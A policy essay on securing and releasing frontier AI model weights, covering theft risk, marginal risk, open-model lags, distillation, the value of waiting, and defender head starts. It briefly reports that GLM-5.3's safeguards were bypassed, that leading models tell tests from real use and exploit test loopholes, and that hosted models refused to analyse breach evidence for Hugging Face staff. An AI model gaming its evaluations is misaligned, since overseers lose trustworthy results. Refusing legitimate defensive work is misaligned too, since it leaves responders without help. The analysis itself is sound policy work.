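Fukushima's designers made this kind of mistake when they grossly underestimated the size of the earthquake that could cause a tsunami there, according to Synolakis and Kânoğlu's *The Fukushima accident was preventable*. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, blamed a widespread belief in Japan that such an accident was "simply unthinkable", World Nuclear News reported in *Complacency contributed to Fukushima accident, says Amano*. Claiming to have practically eliminated an accident could encourage the same belief. The IAEA tries to prevent this by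 insisting that plants still prepare for emergencies. A developer that believes theft is almost impossible should likewise have a plan for responding to one.

### What the rule would require for theft

A developer can hardly make theft physically impossible while it keeps a working copy of the model. It could come fairly close by connecting the servers to the outside world only through a very slow cable. For example, copying a two-terabyte file of weights over a cable that carries 32 kilobytes a second would take about two years, by which time the model might be out of date. But if each user receives 50 tokens a second, at four bytes per token, that cable could serve only about 160 people at a time. A thief could also shorten the transfer by compressing the file, and the slow cable would not stop an employee from carrying a disk out of the building.

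The developer would therefore have to show that theft is extremely unlikely. According to the IAEA, the yearly chance of core damage at a new nuclear plant is typically supposed to be below 1 in 100,000. The 2% used in the examples above is 2,000 times as high. RAND's experts could not agree on whether any system would seriously hinder the most capable states, so nobody can yet have high confidence in a figure like 1 in 100,000.

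Theft also differs from the hazards for which engineers developed the rule. A thief, unlike a tsunami, looks for the weakest point in the defences and can try again after failing. Past attacks are therefore a worse guide to future attacks than past floods are to future floods. Thompson and colleagues leave malicious acts out of their paper. The IAEA's draft on external events also excludes sabotage, though it says the methods might apply.

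Read literally, the rule would forbid a developer from creating or keeping any model whose theft would have unacceptable consequences. That would also rule out hosted access, on which most of the benefits depend. But the rule applies only if nobody can mitigate the consequences, so the developer could instead make a theft less harmful by filtering the training data or keeping the hazardous material in a separate database. The IAEA recommends considering practical elimination early in a plant's design, when extra safety features are easier to add. Filtering is likewise easier early in a model's development.

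A simpler rule might be more realistic for theft. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. The equivalent for AI would be that no single failure, such as a dishonest employee, a stolen password or a software flaw, may give a thief a model's complete dangerous capability. Nobody would have to estimate a tiny probability, and a developer could test the rule by giving an attack team one employee's access and seeing how far it gets.

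British nuclear regulation has another demanding but achievable standard, which requires operators to make risks as low as reasonably practicable. Even operators that meet a fixed numerical limit must take further precautions if these are reasonable. A similar rule for theft would let a developer run a valuable model before anyone can prove that it is safe from every intelligence agency, but would require the developer to keep improving its security. The weakness is that a company under commercial pressure may interpret "reasonably" in its own favour.

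### What the rule would require for open release

Practical elimination is much easier to apply to an open release, because the developer can prevent one by not publishing the weights. The developer still has to prevent accidental or hasty publication. It could require several people to approve any release and make sure that no employee can upload the weights alone. It would also have to consider what happens if it goes bankrupt and a buyer acquires the weights with its other assets.

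A developer that publishes a model's weights is certain to lose control of the model, so it has to argue that the consequences would be acceptable. That means running a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. The developer also needs a safety margin, as a nuclear designer does for hazards worse than those in the plan. For a published model, the margin has to cover better training methods and tools that people may invent later. Nobody knows how large that margin should be, so two careful developers could reach different conclusions from the same test results.

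If the developer can't show this, the rule forbids publication, however useful the model would be.

### The benefits that a fixed limit ignores

The main objection to a fixed limit is that it ignores the benefits people give up. Suppose publishing a model would bring benefits worth 100 units but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leading to a disaster that does 50,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 50 units, so publishing has a net expected benefit of 50. A rule that allows no more than a 1-in-100,000 chance of the disaster would still forbid it. Researchers who need to study the weights, hospitals that can't send patient data to another company and countries that fear being cut off would all lose real benefits.

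Defenders of a fixed limit can answer that the 0.1% figure is a guess. If the true chance is 0.3%, the expected loss is 150 and publication does more harm than good, and there is no record of past disasters that would let anyone determine which figure is right. A developer that stands to gain from publishing may also be tempted to choose the lower figure. A fixed limit makes that harder, but somebody still has to judge which outcomes are unacceptable and what counts as extremely unlikely.

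A better reply is that the limit only needs to apply above a capability threshold. Below it, developers could weigh benefits against expected loss as usual, and they could probably publish most models. Above it, people would usually still have hosted access, so they would lose only the additional benefits of having the weights.

This makes the fixed limit reasonable for open release. It is less convincing for theft, because applying it literally would also rule out hosted access, and a less careful developer might build the same model anyway. For theft, the single-failure rule and the duty to keep reducing risk seem more sensible, at least until security is good enough to support a credible claim of practical elimination.

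The threshold is also abrupt, since a model just below it may be published freely and one that scores slightly higher may not be published at all. Tests of dangerous abilities are not precise enough to separate the two reliably. A developer could also stop testing as soon as it has a score below the threshold. A regulator could reduce both problems by setting the threshold somewhat below the level it considers unacceptable and by having outsiders do the tests, but the lower threshold would also block some models that are safe to publish.

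A threshold based only on what a model can do would also block the release of models whose dangerous abilities are already freely available elsewhere. Blocking them would give up the benefits of publication and prevent almost no harm.

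## What others could already do without the weights

Publishing a model that can help someone break into a hospital's network adds little danger if the same person could already download an equally good one. A release's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do. In the earlier comparison of a theft with a jailbreak, marginal risk affects both the monthly harm *r* and the useful life *L* of the stolen weights.

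### Marginal risk since 2024

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) set out the framework that later reports used to assess how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models and older technologies such as web search. An analyst first identifies the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. The analyst then describes the risk that would exist without open models, the defences already in place, the evidence that open models add to the risk, and how easily defenders could respond. Finally, the analyst states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

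Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to bioweapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Showing that a model gives accurate information about dangerous viruses, for example, doesn't show that the model adds risk if the same information is on the internet.

They worked through two cases themselves. In early 2024 they thought open models added little to the danger from automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had good tools and nobody had shown that open models were helping attackers. They found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images made without the subject's consent. People had long used Photoshop to make such images, but open image generators made it much easier for non-experts, who could use versions adapted to show a particular person.

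The US government took a similar approach that July, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA, 2024) recommended that the government monitor open-weight models without restricting them. According to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency assessed the risks specific to open weights, not the general risks of AI.

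Kapoor and colleagues compared the world with open models to a world without them, but by 2026 that baseline had changed. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the extent to which releasing a model increases risk beyond that from existing models or other technologies, and existing models now include many open ones. A release that would have looked dangerous compared with a search engine can therefore look harmless compared with an open model people downloaded a month earlier.

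### How far open models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. For each open model, Raschka found the first day on which a closed model had scored at least as high on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. The best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before 3 December. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

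Raschka's figures for earlier releases show no obvious trend. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind this July.

Open models are further behind closed ones in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open model on an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that it scored where closed models had been six to seven months earlier. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives average lags of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, so differences between Raschka's and Epoch's methods don't fully explain the wider gap in cybersecurity.

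In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity, down from a lag of six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers 70 short tasks and some simulated attacks on whole networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On a 32-step network attack, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

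All of these numbers depend on the choice of test. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 on the index Raschka used, but *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it beat Fable 5.1 by 55 to 53 on another index from the same company. An older analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Some open models may have seen the public questions during training, so the shorter estimate could be too low.

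Even a lag of a few months probably has some value to defenders. In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that open models had made it pointless to debate restrictions on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. But Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, say that the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, which gave them a head start before attackers had a similar model. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had chosen to restrict Mythos Preview, so they have an interest in this conclusion. The organisations also still had to fix the flaws they found.

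Mythos Preview's head start ended in August, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3. Like Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks by itself, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes giving the model security fixes that Mozilla had published for the Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. The model used them to work out how to attack six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 of computing each. Someone who wants to do this no longer needs to steal a model, so a stolen copy of Mythos Preview would add much less for this task today than it would have in April.

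### Distillation as a way to catch up

Some of the progress in open models may come from distilling the closed models they are catching up with. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger hosted model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer still needs a decent model to start with and plenty of computing power. If distillation works well enough, though, it gives the developer much of what a thief would get, and the developer can then publish the resulting model.

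On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation has narrowed the gap between Chinese and American models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) cites an unnamed US official who said Washington considers it the main reason, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several.

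佘 (2026) defends the Chinese companies in a Chinese technology column, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. 佘 cites Moonshot's statement that Kimi K3's gains came mainly from original changes to the model's design, and adds that Kimi improved again in October, after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. Neither argument is conclusive. A company can redesign its model and also train it on a rival's answers, and answers collected before the defences improved are still useful.

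How long a stolen model would keep its lead depends partly on how much distillation has helped open models catch up. If distillation explains most of the catch-up, stricter identity checks and rate limits on hosted models would slow open models down, and a stolen model would keep its lead for longer. If it explains little, open models will probably remain only a short way behind, whatever American companies do about their customers' accounts.

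### Who gains most from a release

An intelligence agency, a hospital's security team and a teenager don't find substitutes equally fast, so a single lag can't show who benefits from a release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this difference mathematically.

Suppose first that the developer keeps its model closed. Each group may still obtain an adequate substitute through theft, distillation, its own research or somebody else's release. Commey describes the speed by a rate *λ* (lambda). A group that still lacks a substitute has the same chance of getting one in the next month, however long it has already waited. Its average wait is 1/*λ* years, and the probability that it has a substitute by time *t* is

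1 − e^(−*λt*)

where e is about 2.718. Let *q* stand for how much capability the model gives the group. If the developer publishes the weights, the group has all of *q* immediately. Without the release, its expected capability at time *t* would have been *q* × (1 − e^(−*λt*)). The release therefore adds the difference:

*q* × e^(−*λt*)

The faster a group would have found a substitute anyway, the less it gains.

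In one of Commey's examples, the model is equally useful to attackers and defenders (*q* = 1), but attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at a rate of 1.5. On average, attackers would wait five years for a substitute and defenders eight months. After one year, the release has added about 0.82 (e^(−0.2)) to the attackers' expected capability and about 0.22 (e^(−1.5)) to the defenders'. The attackers have gained about 3.7 times as much, because most of the defenders would have had a substitute by then without the release.

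With the two rates swapped, the defenders gain 3.7 times as much. Commey takes this possibility seriously, because a state or a large criminal group may be able to steal or distil a model when a small organisation can't. Keeping the model closed could then delay defenders more than the attackers it was supposed to stop. But attackers can still gain more from a release if the model is more useful to them. If they find substitutes four times as fast as defenders (rates of 2 and 0.5) but get five times as much capability from the model, the release adds 0.68 to the attackers' capability after a year and 0.61 to the defenders'.

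Unskilled attackers are a separate group in the calculation. They can hardly steal or distil anything, so their *λ* may be close to zero, and a release would then give them almost the full *q*.

The formula measures the attacker's gain on only one date. At the end of a year, it shows no gain for an attacker who would have found a substitute after eleven months, even though the theft or release gave that attacker the model eleven months sooner. Commey's fuller calculation accounts for this by adding up harm over time.

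The calculation also includes a term, *I*, for irreversible loss. This term covers expected losses that arise because nobody can recall the weights and that the other terms leave out. It excludes ordinary misuse, which those terms already cover. To decide whether to publish, one scales each group's gain by the good or harm it is likely to do, then compares the defenders' total with the attackers' total plus *I*.

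For example, suppose that all gains count equally and the rates favour the defenders, who gain 0.82, while sophisticated attackers gain 0.22 and unskilled attackers gain 0.3. The release is then ahead by 0.3 before subtracting any irreversible loss, *I*. It stays ahead if *I* is 0.1 but falls behind if *I* is 0.4. Commey's own values for *I* are assumptions. A closed model can also have an irreversible loss, for instance if somebody breaks into the provider, but Commey's baseline sets this to zero.

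### Four policies and 2,048 settings

Commey used the fuller calculation to compare four policies: keeping the model closed, giving selected defenders a head start before publishing it, publishing it at once with default safeguards, and publishing it with almost none. The comparison covered 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, including the substitution rates, the amount of unskilled misuse, the benefits of openness and the size of the irreversible loss. The table gives the share of combinations in which each policy produced the best overall result, first for Commey's main input ranges and then for wider ones.

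| Policy | Best in this share of settings, main ranges | Wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once with default safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Give defenders a head start, then publish | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Keep the model closed | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Publish with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Commey warns that these shares are not probabilities. Publishing with safeguards doesn't have a 43.6% chance of being the right decision, because nobody knows how likely each combination is. The shares also depend heavily on the ranges. Keeping the model closed is best in 7.7% of settings when the ranges are narrow and in 32.3% when they are wide, so an analyst could shift the result considerably toward a preferred answer by choosing the ranges.

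Whether keeping the model closed is best depends more on the amount of unskilled misuse than on how quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes. In the quarter of settings with the least unskilled misuse, keeping the model closed is best 2.5% of the time, compared with 38.2% in the quarter with the most. It is best in 25.3% of settings where sophisticated attackers are slowest to find substitutes and 12.9% where they are fastest. This counts against a common argument for release, that states will get the capability anyway. Even if they will, the decision may depend more on what everyone else would do with it.

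The model assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, which is a weakness because another company's open release reaches both groups on the same day. The groups then differ in whether they can use it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, which an intelligence agency can easily find but a small hospital probably can't. The published lags therefore can't simply be converted into values of *λ*, and Commey doesn't attempt the conversion.

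### The benefits of openness

Marginal risk is only one consideration in deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework provides no way to weigh marginal risk against the benefits of publishing, or to count what people lose when a developer withholds a model.

Some defenders have no good alternative to open weights. Hugging Face staff first tried hosted commercial models to analyse the more than 17,000 recorded events of July's break-in at the company. Those models refused, apparently because real attack commands in the evidence triggered their safeguards, and the staff then used GLM 5.2. Commey suggests that providers could offer identified emergency responders a special mode, or that organisations could keep a vetted model on their own machines without anyone publishing it. The case is therefore a stronger argument for giving defenders access than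 for giving it to everyone.

Openness also lets more people look for faults. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that outsiders can check whether a model behaves as its developer claims, and that testers can attack it with the same tools a real attacker would use. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.ai, which has an interest in open release. But Kapoor and colleagues, most of them at universities and nonprofits, make much the same argument, and add that outside scrutiny has often revealed problems developers missed, especially ones that affect marginalised groups.

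Scientists need the weights for some kinds of research. Someone studying how a model works internally can't learn enough from its answers alone, and AISI uses open-weight models for part of its own safety research. Companies also regularly retire hosted models, and then nobody can repeat the experiments that used them. Even with the weights, researchers usually need the training data to find out where a model's bias came from, and most developers of open-weight models don't publish it.

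Users of an open model can keep their confidential data private and don't risk a sudden withdrawal like that of Fable 5. They can also run the model where the internet is unreliable and choose which outputs to allow, a choice that a closed model's developer makes for everybody.

Open models increase competition because a small company can build a product without first paying to train a leading model. Kapoor and colleagues doubt, however, that open models will do much about the concentration of power among chip makers. Open models are also often cheaper to use, which helps attackers too. AISI estimated that a long attack on its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

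They also expect open models to make the market more varied, so that a single flaw is less likely to affect everyone. Tse and colleagues are less sure, because if a few open models underlie most applications, any flaws in those models spread to all those applications.

The marginal benefits of a release, like its marginal risks, depend on what existing open models can already do. If an equally good open model exists, a new one adds little danger, but it also adds little for researchers or hospitals, who could use the old one. A release that goes well beyond existing open models brings the most new benefit and the most new risk, so considering marginal risk makes the decision easy mainly when the choice matters little.

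### Problems with marginal risk

Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Bengio and colleagues warn that increases which look acceptable one at a time can add up to a large one, as in the earlier example of fifteen releases that each added 5%. Two releases can be enough to cause the problem. Suppose two companies are about to publish models that could help an amateur make a weapon, and no such model is available yet. Each company can truthfully say its release will add almost nothing, because the other model is coming anyway. If both publish, the public gains the entire capability, and neither company has counted it in its assessment.

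A company that releases its model's weights when an equivalent model is already permanently available can reasonably argue that withholding them would achieve little. But this makes the first company to release responsible for nearly all of the irreversible loss, and that company can't excuse itself by pointing to a rival that only might have released its own.

Assessments of marginal risk also tend to be vague about who already has the capability. A state laboratory may gain nothing from a model that would greatly help an amateur. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, wants developers to specify the attacker before testing, much as medical researchers specify their analysis before a trial. This profile would cover the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Without it, two teams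 could test the same model and disagree about its marginal risk because they had different attackers in mind.

Kapoor and colleagues' example of sexual images illustrates this. Skilled Photoshop users could already make such pictures, so an assessment based on them would have found little marginal risk. The harm grew because people without those skills could now do the same. The objection is much weaker when the substitute is another open model, since unskilled people can download that too, often with its refusals already removed.

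Theft is different because a thief can choose the best model there is, which no open model matches yet. Someone without the stolen copy would have to use the best open model, which is months behind. Published lags understate this advantage because they are measured from a closed model's public release, and a thief may take the model earlier. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores sooner with private models. If a thief copies a model three months before its release, and open models catch up six and a half months after the release, the thief is ahead for nine and a half months.

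AI models first beat AISI's small test network in April and its hardest one by December. At that pace, a thief with a nine-month lead could have an ability that no open model comes close to matching.

Stealing a model gives the thief an advantage only until someone publishes an equivalent. If developers agreed to stop publishing models above some level of danger, and kept to the agreement, an equivalent might not appear for years. This would prevent harm from open releases, but it would also keep a stolen model valuable for much longer, so developers would have to guard their weights better than they do now.

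## The value of waiting before an irreversible release

A developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can't recall them once they are public. Keeping them closed for now therefore lets the developer act on what it learns in the meantime. A plain comparison of benefits and harms leaves out this value of waiting, which economists call quasi-option value.

The idea comes from the economics of nature conservation. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible choices such as whether to develop or preserve a piece of land. Standard cost-benefit analysis compares the expected value of developing the land now with the expected value of preserving it permanently. They showed that this comparison favours development too much when development is irreversible and people will later learn more about what they have lost. The OECD's *Quasi-option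 value*, a chapter from a guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, uses the example of a forest. A farmer can predict fairly well what crops on cleared land would earn, but nobody has examined millions of the species that live in such forests. An owner who waits can keep the forest if it turns out to contain something valuable, and clear it otherwise.

Waiting has this value only if the outcome is uncertain, the step is irreversible, and the delay brings information that could change the decision. A developer could take a reversible step now and undo it after learning more. If the developer learns nothing new by waiting, it faces the same choice later and has lost the benefits it would have had in the meantime. Waiting can be better on average, so even a developer that isn't averse to risk can have reason to wait.

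Publishing a powerful model's weights is irreversible, and its consequences are usually uncertain. Whether a developer learns enough by waiting is harder to establish.

### A two-period example

Suppose a model provides 10 units of benefit per period if its weights are open and 6 if the developer only hosts it. There is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous. At the end of the first period, the developer finds out whether it is. If it is dangerous, having its weights open in the second period causes 30 units of harm, for a net loss of 20.

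| Policy | Period one | Period two if safe (80%) | Period two if dangerous (20%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open now | 10 | 10 | −20 | 14 |
| Never open | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Host first, open only if safe | 6 | 10 | 6 | 15.2 |
| Open now, close again if dangerous (impossible in practice) | 10 | 10 | 6 | 19.2 |

A developer that considers only the first two policies will publish, because 14 is more than 12. Hosting the model for one period first is better than either.

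If the developer could undo an open release, publishing at once would be worth 19.2 units. Irreversibility therefore lowers the value of opening now by 5.2 units, which is the 20% chance of wanting the weights back multiplied by the 26 units gained by getting them back (from −20 to 6). Waiting recovers only 1.2 of the 5.2 units, because the developer gives up 4 units of benefits from openness in the first period.

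The best policy depends on the probability *p* of the danger. Opening now is worth 20 − 30*p* and hosting first is worth 16 − 4*p*, so hosting first is better once *p* exceeds about 15%. A developer that treats the decision as now or never compares opening now only with never opening, and will open the model whenever *p* is below about 27%. If *p* is between 15% and 27%, that developer will publish a model it should have hosted first.

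### Two measures of the value of waiting

Economists measure the value of waiting in two ways, which give 3.2 and 1.2 in this example. Traeger (2013) explains the difference in *What's the Option?*.

Quasi-option value is the value of the new information to a developer that has already decided to wait. Without the information, the developer would keep hosting in the second period, because hosting is worth 6 and opening would be worth only 4 on average. Its total would be 12. With the information the total is 15.2, so the quasi-option value is 3.2. Michael Hanemann gave this interpretation in 1989.

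Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the other measure for business investment in a 1994 book. They compared a firm that could build a factory to the holder of a financial option, who can buy a share at a fixed price but doesn't have to yet. Their option value is how much more a decision is worth when it can be postponed than when it must be made now or never. In the example, the best now-or-never choice is to open, which is worth 14, so the gain from being able to wait is 1.2.

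Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two measures were equivalent. The proof cancels the value of acting at once from both sides of a subtraction, which is valid only if waiting would be at least as good as acting even without new information. In the example, waiting without new information is worth 12 and acting at once is worth 14, so the cancellation changes the result from 1.2 to 3.2. Traeger credits a 2005 paper by Mensink and Requate with clearing up the confusion, but the OECD chapter still ends by defining quasi-option value as the gain over the best immediate choice, which is Dixit and Pindyck's measure.

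A positive quasi-option value doesn't by itself justify waiting. If the chance of danger is 5%, the information is still worth 1.3 to a developer that waits, but opening now is worth 18.5 and hosting first only 15.8. Under Traeger's rule, the developer should open now only if the advantage over never opening is greater than the quasi-option value plus the value of being able to open later without learning anything. In the original example, the advantage is 2, the quasi-option value is 3.2 and the last term is zero, so the developer should wait.

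Analysts using a risk framework can get the same answer without either measure by adding "host first, then decide" to the list of policies and comparing the totals. They shouldn't also subtract a penalty for irreversibility from the value of opening now. That value, 14, already includes the expected harm of a release that nobody can undo, so the penalty would count that harm twice.

### When waiting gains little

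The example assumes that one period of hosting always reveals a danger. Suppose it reveals only half of dangerous models, and the developer publishes whenever it finds nothing. Hosting first is then worth 12.6, less than publishing immediately. The developer would have to catch at least 77% of dangerous models for the delay to be worthwhile. That may be difficult because, as Tse and colleagues note, leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

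A developer also can't learn from hosting a model what strangers would do after retraining its weights. It can answer part of that question without publishing anything by running a worst-case test like the one on gpt-oss. It can learn more by publishing a smaller version first and watching what people do with it. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early language model it announced in 2019. According to Commey, OpenAI published the largest version 264 days after the announcement.

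Estimates of the effect elsewhere vary widely. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the cost of losing the chance to spend a year learning more was over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

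The theory is also less certain when the choice is one of degree, such as how many outside partners should receive the weights. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result covers only all-or-nothing choices and cases where benefits rise in a straight line, so it doesn't show that a developer should hand out fewer copies now if it will know more next year. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) discusses a counterexample from Epstein (1980), in which a firm buys machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. If workers can't easily replace machines, the prospect of learning the price can lead the firm to buy more machines, because otherwise it couldn't expand if the price turned out high.

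Narain and colleagues reply that this firm is still keeping its options open, since more machines can mean more flexibility. They consider the real exceptions special and probably unimportant in practice. Two of the three helped create the theory, so they aren't neutral. But the dispute hardly matters for open release, because publishing the weights is close to all or nothing. The decision about partners is less clear, because a developer that relies on their tests to learn about its model may have good reason to give out more copies early.

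Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. In the OECD's example of global warming, a government that waits for better science avoids spending money it can't recover, but the planet warms in the meantime and may not cool again. Similarly, if hackers steal a hospital's patient records because the hospital had no good tool for finding its own weaknesses, releasing the model a year later won't undo the theft. In the two-period example, any such loss worth more than 1.2 makes opening now the better choice.

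A less careful rival may also publish an equally dangerous model between the two periods. Society then gets 6 in the first period and, in the second, the average result of having an open model, which is 4. The total is 10, compared with 14 if the careful developer had published at the start. If the chance of this is *r*, waiting is worth 15.2 − 5.2*r*, which is better than publishing at the start only if *r* is below about 23%.

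The same formula applies if a thief publishes the weights during the first period, but a 2% chance of theft lowers the value of waiting only to 15.1. A rival's release is much more likely. Two careful companies would do best if both waited, but each would rather publish now if it thought the other had a one-in-four chance of being about to publish.

### Letting defenders go first

Waiting can be useful even if the developer learns nothing new, because it can give other people time to prepare. If defenders can use the model during the wait, the delay is also less likely to harm them.

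*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) examines this with a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer moves first. It can release a new model to everyone, withhold it from both sides, or give it to the defender alone for a chosen number of rounds before releasing it to everyone. The game lasts 48 rounds, each representing a week. The attacker uses the previous model until the new one becomes public.

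The defender and attacker then race over one or more software flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users take another nine weeks to install it everywhere. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit. It can instead work backwards from the shipped patch, as GLM-5.3 later did with Mozilla's fixes for Firefox. Each side attempts one step a week, and its chance of success depends on the model it has. An attack does damage in proportion to the share of users who haven't installed the patch.

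When both sides have the same model, the attacker finishes first on average, largely because it has fewer tasks. With Claude Mythos Preview, the estimated weekly chance of success is 31% for finding a flaw, 26% for writing an exploit, 31% for writing a patch and 37% for testing one. The average time for a task, in weeks, is 1 divided by its weekly chance. For a single flaw, the attacker needs about 7 weeks to find it and write an exploit (1/0.31 + 1/0.26), while the defender needs about 10 to find it, write and test a patch, and spend a week shipping it. An attacker with only the older Claude Opus 4.6 has weekly chances of 22% for finding a flaw and 14% for writing an exploit, so it needs about 12 weeks. The defender therefore finishes first on average only if it alone has the new model.

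If both sides always have the same model, better models don't help the defender much. Moving from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks in the game from 0.27 to 0.34 and barely changes the defender's losses (13.8 against 13.2, where 1 is the damage from one week's attack when no users have the patch). Giving the defender a head start with Mythos Preview brings attack frequency back down to 0.27. The best head start is 24 rounds, or about 168 days, when there are two flaws to race over, and 12 rounds when there is only one.

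Landolt and colleagues repeated the calculation 150 times for each of four steps from an older model to a newer one, varying the weekly chances. A head start was the best policy in 80% to 95% of the runs. These percentages overstate the support for a head start, because the chances and their range of uncertainty came from five simulated experts, all played by the language model GPT-5.1. The differences between runs therefore mostly reflect variation in one model's answers. The researchers also had no data on what a week's delay costs the developer, so they picked a cost at which the best head start was neither zero nor the maximum. A head start of some length remained best across the costs they examined, but the 168-day figure depends on the cost they chose.

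Two other simplifications have opposite effects. The defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which makes defence too easy, while the attacker cares only about doing damage and ignores the cost, which makes attacks too frequent. Experience gives the idea some support. Mozilla reportedly used early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6.

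A more serious problem is that the attacker in the game can't get the new model, or anything like it, until the developer releases it. In reality, attackers can steal a model, distil one or download a competitor's. The release of GLM-5.3 ended the head start with Mythos Preview in less than five months, before the 168 days were up.

Commey's model includes this possibility. Selected defenders receive the model at the start and put their protections in place at a rate *μ* (mu), so that they take 1/*μ* years on average. Attackers find a substitute at a rate *λ*, and the developer publishes the model after *τ* (tau) years. The head start succeeds only if the defenders finish before either of the other two events. The probability of this is

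*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

The fraction at the front is the chance that the defenders beat the attackers if the developer never publishes. The part in brackets reduces that chance to account for publication.

Suppose defenders take two years on average (*μ* = 0.5) and attackers take three months to find a substitute (*λ* = 4). A one-year head start then succeeds about 11% of the time. Extending it barely helps, because even an unlimited head start would succeed only about 11% of the time. If the defenders worked twice as fast, the chance would rise to about 20%. With Commey's baseline values, defenders take about five months and attackers about a year, and a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time.

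The formula describes a single typical defender, whereas thousands of organisations would finish at very different times. It also leaves out patches that don't work and partners who leak the model. Still, it shows why the length of a head start is a poor measure of its worth. Commey suggests tying publication to results, such as tested patches and protected systems, instead of to a date. A developer that does this still needs some limit, or one slow organisation could delay the release indefinitely.

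### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3

GLM-5.3 is the clearest recent case of a staged release, in which the developer widens access step by step. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. The company wrote in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability had developed faster than expected. Z.ai had trained the model to find software flaws, but its skill at exploiting them grew more than the company intended, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of that skill, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. The best American models scored above 75%.

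Selected security partners tested GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before Z.ai widened access. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that only vetted partners could use the model's most sensitive exploit features. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws and published a list of 2,436 flaws its models had found in 269 projects. It released the weights on 28 August, after two extra weeks of safety evaluation, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

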